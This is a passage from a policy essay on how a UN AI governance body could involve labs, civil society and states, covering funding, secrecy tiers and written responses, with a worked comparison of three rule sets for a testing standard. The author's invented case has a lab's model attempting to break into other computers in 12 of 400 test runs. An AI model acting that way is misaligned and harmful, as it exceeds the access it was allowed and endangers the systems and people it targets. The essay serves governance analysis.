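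People would still disagree about which group some participants belong in. A professor whose laboratory runs on a Google grant could sit with the researchers or the companies. The Global Network Initiative would not fit neatly into any group because its membership is mixed. The simplest rule is probably to classify people by who pays them and publish the classification so that others can challenge it.

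Technical working groups would do more for a testing standard than observer seats, because they would let labs and civil society groups help draft it. The danger is that a policy choice can be mistaken for a technical one. For example, the choice between a five-day and a ten-day test depends partly on statistics and partly on how much risk the public should bear. Engineers can estimate how many failures the shorter test would miss, and states should then choose the length.

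Giving companies a vote is the hardest choice to justify. If each of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had one vote, the nine American ones would have a majority of the company votes. Giving larger labs more votes would make this worse, while a regional quota would give votes to firms that do not build frontier AI. Camelli and de Mooij warn that small states could end up negotiating with companies whose technical advantage has become political influence; a vote would give those companies formal power as well.

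States could instead exclude labs when choosing thresholds and penalties. This would be much milder than the tobacco convention's rules, because labs would already have given evidence. To catch mistakes, the body could publish the near-final text and give everyone, including labs, ten days to point out any part that is impossible to carry out.

### The proposal from the Global Network Initiative

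The most detailed requests from civil society come from the project Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI). The Global Network Initiative and CCG, the Delhi research centre, started it for the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. They wanted it to bring in more people from the "Global Majority", roughly Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

Hickock (2026), in *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation*, written with three colleagues, put the project's requests to the Global Dialogue's Co-Chairs that March:

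- a timetable of consultations, a public archive of written submissions, and summaries explaining how contributions affected decisions
- working groups, steering committees or expert groups that help to shape the agenda and the outcome
- sessions that mix governments, companies and civil society
- help with travel costs and visas

The working groups would run through 2026 and part of 2027 and write papers for the Co-Chairs. Hickock's suggested topics include protecting Indigenous peoples' knowledge from AI companies and finding public money for AI in poorer countries. In September 2026, the project began recruiting for its own policy working groups, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI governance (MAP-AI)*. These groups can produce proposals, but the UN does not have to consider them.

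The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* adds two inexpensive ideas. Organisers could hold consultations at conferences NGOs already attend, such as RightsCon, and check what happened to earlier promises before collecting new ones.

The proposal handles openness well but gives little detail on the role of labs. Hickock asks civil society to raise local needs, technical experts to say what is feasible, and companies to uphold new norms and coordinate their work on goals such as sustainable development. In her statement, she does not ask companies for test results or incident logs. She also doesn't explain who would choose the members of a working group, how they would declare conflicts of interest, or what would happen if a group could not agree.

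### The proposal from New York University

Camelli and de Mooij, whose paper the Norwegian government funded, suggest a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with six annexes. One annex would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models, including risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. Governments would produce the roadmap over two years:

1. **Scoping, months 0 to 6.** The organisers consult widely and map existing initiatives, and governments endorse the six annexes.
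2. **Exploration, months 6 to 18.** Roundtables discuss each theme, mainly using papers from the Scientific Panel. Companies, NGOs and academics send written submissions for the draft annexes.
3. **Synthesis, months 18 to 24.** Governments negotiate a first draft, revise it after regional consultations and send the result to the General Assembly.

A small reference group of governments, companies, academics, civil society and technical experts would advise the secretariat only on procedure. The Scientific Panel would handle scientific assessment. The plan also includes online consultations, regional workshops and targets for the balance between groups. Governments would keep full control of the text.

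Other governments could accept this plan more easily than one that gave outsiders a share in decisions, and NGOs would know from its schedule what to send and when. But the governments would settle the six subjects in the first phase, before most of the written evidence arrived. A group that wanted a seventh annex, such as one on the environmental harms of AI, would have six months to get it included.

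The paper gives no figures for its balance targets and does not say who would select the reference group. It also does not cover conflicts of interest, trade secrets or travel funding. Its schedule has slipped, because the first Dialogue ended with a summary by its two Co-Chairs instead of the hoped-for agreement among governments on an outline.

### Other designs

The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), whose members include Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and the CyberPeace Institute, asked that participants from outside government get at least half of the speaking time. It also asked for a civil-society representative to help the Co-Chairs, including with their summary, and for regular reports on which contributions they had used or rejected. It backed an earlier letter from more than thirty organisations, Derechos Digitales' *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co-Chairs* (2026).

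Equal time would leave governments little time to speak. The Geneva programme had about six hours of plenary sessions, and half of that, divided among 163 delegations, would give each about 66 seconds. The coalition's request makes more sense for the thematic sessions, where governments and others can answer each other and not every country needs to speak. A single representative, on the other hand, would have to speak for groups that disagree about whether to concentrate on frontier AI at all.

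*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) makes a narrower proposal for the summits that governments hold outside the UN. A core group of countries would negotiate agreements on advanced AI, with major AI companies as observers. The group would periodically review the membership criteria, which could include technical capability, experience in governing AI and geographical diversity. The paper acknowledges that deciding which countries and companies count as "AI-leading" is not straightforward.

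A small core group like this could move faster than all 193 UN member states. But if labs were the only observers, nobody present could contradict a lab's account of its own tests, so the group would also need independent evaluators as observers.

A proposal called the Citizens' Track would gather input from people who belong to no organisation. PAIRS, a group that works on public participation in AI, and the Geneva Graduate Institute's Global Governance Centre want to support hundreds of local assemblies. *Governing AI Together* reports that these assemblies would pass their views to UN and national processes at agreed "docking points". Organisers were still discussing who should pay, and favoured several funders and some local money to keep the assemblies independent. They would also need a fair way to combine the assemblies' views into a form negotiators could use. Assemblies are better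 suited to questions about acceptable risk than to the details of a test.

### Who picks the representatives?

Demand for places will probably far exceed supply. Almost 200 people and organisations submitted 366 expressions of interest in leading the four thematic sessions at Geneva, according to a letter from the United Nations (2026). Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* explains that each session had two co-chairs, so there were eight places.

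Participants at the MAP-AI meeting in Geneva asked how the organisers had chosen contributors. Some described consultations as "more monologue than dialogue", according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). Co-Chair Egriselda López acknowledged that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing, partly because of language barriers.

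If the secretariat chooses the participants, it can act quickly and balance regions, but a nervous official may avoid outspoken groups. If states choose, an NGO may need the approval of the government it criticises. NGOs could elect their own representatives, though groups that already know each other would probably win. In April 2025 a group of organisations asked for safeguards against "corporate capture and/or state dominance" in how the Scientific Panel's members are chosen (ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025)).

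A mixed system might meet that request. Civil-society networks and unaffiliated groups could nominate three candidates for each seat, and a small independent committee could choose among them and publish its reasons. A state could object on stated grounds, such as a false declaration of funding, and the committee would decide whether the objection was valid.

### Travel and company money

Travel is a modest expense for an international body. If a trip costs $4,000, bringing 40 NGO representatives to three meetings a year costs $480,000. The difficulty is deciding who pays. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* calls for sustained, independent funding from governments, foundations, international institutions and responsible companies. But a grant from a lab to one of its critics would be hard to call independent, even with no conditions attached.

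Money doesn't guarantee a visa either. The Global Digital Rights Coalition suggests that organisers let people take part online and consider visa rules when choosing a host country. After Geneva, five civil-society coalitions asked the secretariat, in a report published by the Global Network Initiative, to help with visas and to make any panel changes at least two weeks in advance. Two weeks is still too short for a speaker who needs a Swiss visa, because a normal decision can take 15 days. Inviting speakers two or three months ahead would help more.

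Company donations to the body itself are a bigger concern. The UN's digital office, which supports both AI bodies, relies heavily on voluntary funding. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* calls for clear, public criteria for vetting outside money and for rules that stop sponsors from using it to gain political influence or privileged market access.

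The strictest funding rule would be to refuse money from any company that the standards would cover. The body could afford this if governments paid, but they gave the Global Dialogue no new money from the UN's regular budget. A pooled fund that took no more than 5 per cent of its income from any one donor would make the body less dependent on any single lab, though the labs might still share an interest in a weak standard.

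Compulsory fees would be better than donations from labs, because a lab that disliked one of the body's drafts could not threaten to stop paying. Host states could charge labs according to the computing power they use and send the money to the body. A host state could still threaten to withhold that money, which is a familiar problem.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Labs have two legitimate reasons for secrecy. Rivals could copy their training methods, and criminals could use prompts that get past a model's safeguards. But the public doesn't need to see the prompts to learn that a model gave dangerous answers to 14 of 50 of them.

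A UN body could sort information from labs into three layers. It would publish results and a general description of the test. A few security-cleared staff could read the details needed to check those results. The most dangerous material would stay with the host state's regulator, which would confirm in writing that it matched the public summary. Labs would have to justify each item they wanted to withhold, so they could not mark a whole report as secret.

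UN immunity would protect a whistleblower's letter, but it also generally stops a lab from suing the UN if an official leaks the lab's files. Labs might therefore refuse to send anything about training, even if very few people could read it.

This secrecy would put smaller states at a disadvantage. A country with no cleared experts would have to trust the staff, and the host state's regulator might want to protect that state's companies. Each regional group of states could appoint one cleared expert to read the second layer on the body's premises and tell the group's governments whether the public summary was fair.

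### Answers in writing

Civil-society groups ask for written answers because their past input has had little visible effect. The Global Solutions Initiative recalls that many contributors to the Global Digital Compact saw little evidence that they had affected the talks among states. A duty to answer would make drafters explain why they ignored a piece of evidence, even if they left the draft unchanged, and critics could then challenge a weak explanation.

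Reviewing outside comments can become unmanageable. For the first part of the IPCC's latest assessment, published in 2021, scientists had to respond to more than 78,000 comments. Open comment systems also attract fraud. In 2017 the US telecoms regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake.

A UN body could keep the number of replies manageable by responding to each distinct argument rather than to each submission. If 900 submissions made the same point, the body would answer them together. It would reply separately to new evidence that contradicted the draft, at least 30 days before states voted.

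Requiring written reasons works for a technical draft, because its drafters know why they chose a test, but it works badly for a political compromise. When many governments settle on "should" instead of "must", they may have dozens of reasons, some of which they would never write down. States could reasonably exempt the final bargaining from the requirement, as long as they published the technical draft beside the text they adopted.

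### A testing standard under three sets of rules

This case is invented, and the comparison is the author's own. A UN body is drafting a standard for testing whether a model will break into other computers. The draft requires ten days of simulated tasks before a lab gives the model internet access. It also requires a tester that the lab has not chosen. The body receives five submissions on the draft.

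- **Lab A** sends logs from 400 test runs. Its model tried to break into a computer in 12 of them, and nine of the 12 attempts came after the fifth day.
- **Lab B** asks for a limit of five days. It says that a longer test would delay each release by six weeks, but sends no data.
- **A trade association** to which both labs belong asks for "five to ten days" and wants labs to choose their own testers from an approved list.
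- **An NGO from Senegal**, a country without a frontier lab, has tested a public model. The model followed harmful instructions in 18 of 60 attempts in Wolof and three of 60 in English. The NGO wants tests in several languages.
- **A whistleblower at Lab B** sends a memo which shows that the lab has already run a ten-day test without delaying a release.

One state objects to the NGO and gives no reason.

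The secretariat handles the evidence the same way under all three sets of rules. It asks independent testers to repeat some of Lab A's runs and publishes the results without the prompts. It also has them repeat the Wolof tests. Only six people at Lab B received the memo, so quoting it could expose the whistleblower. The secretariat instead asks every lab how long its past tests took and whether they delayed a release. Lab B must answer truthfully if its host state requires an answer. Otherwise it can decline, and its refusal will appear in the public record.

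Lab A's logs strongly support a ten-day test, since a five-day test would have caught only three of the 12 attempts. The independent testers find a similar pattern, so the drafters keep the longer test. The three models differ in how they handle the NGO, the choice of tester and the languages.

Under sovereignty-based rules, states admit participants through a no-objection procedure, which keeps the NGO out but lets in the two labs, since no state objects to them. The trade association gets in because it already has consultative status. Senegal's government likes the language proposal and presents it as its own. Otherwise the proposal would probably have failed, because no one else in the room had a reason to make it. States decide by consensus, and the labs' host state refuses to accept a tester that its companies have not chosen. The others give way to keep that state in the agreement.

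Under **tripartite rules**, the body copies the ILO's delegations and voting rules. The state's objection makes no difference because an NGO has no seat anyway. The labs work through employers' organisations, and the trade association drafts much of the employers' position. A union hears from the whistleblower and brings up how long earlier tests lasted. In committee, where governments, employers and workers have equal weight, the workers and most governments vote to keep the outside tester.

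The standard then goes to the full conference. If all 193 UN members sent four delegates and everyone voted, adoption would need 515 of 772 votes. The employers' 193 votes could not block it alone, but could with the support of 33 governments. The labs therefore spend the last week lobbying governments, but they win over too few and the standard passes. It includes the language tests only if a government or a union has taken them up.

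Under multistakeholder rules, a board of 24 has eight members each from states, companies, and civil society and research, and adopts a standard with 16 votes. The state can argue against the NGO but cannot exclude it, and the NGO's representative presents the language proposal herself. The eight company members cannot block the text alone, so the board adopts the ten-day test, the outside tester and the language tests. If the board had needed consensus, Lab B could have blocked all three with a single seat.

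| | Sovereignty-based | Tripartite | Multistakeholder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of the objection | NGO stays outside | None, as NGOs have no seat | None, as one state cannot exclude it |
| Labs' formal power | None | Votes through employers' delegates | Up to eight of 24 votes |
| Length of test | Ten days | Ten days | Ten days |
| Who chooses the tester | The lab, from an approved list | Someone other than the lab | Someone other than the lab |
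| Several languages | Yes, because Senegal proposed it | Only if a government or union proposes it | Yes |
| Will the host state apply it? | Probably | Uncertain | Least likely |

The host state is least likely to apply the strictest text. It agreed to the sovereignty-based version and can order its labs to follow it, but it may have voted against the tripartite version and may not have had a seat on the multistakeholder board. Lab B can ignore either of the stricter standards until the host state writes it into law, unless customers or other markets require it.

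This ranking depends on the assumption that the host state dislikes outside testers. If the host state had wanted them, perhaps after a bad accident, states could have agreed by consensus on a standard as strict as the board's and much more likely to become law. The tripartite result similarly depends on the assumption that unions care enough about AI safety to use some of their votes on it.

The state's objection kept the NGO's representative out of the room, but the secretariat still had to publish her Wolof results and respond to them. To suppress the results too, the state would have needed the other states to extend the no-objection procedure to written evidence.
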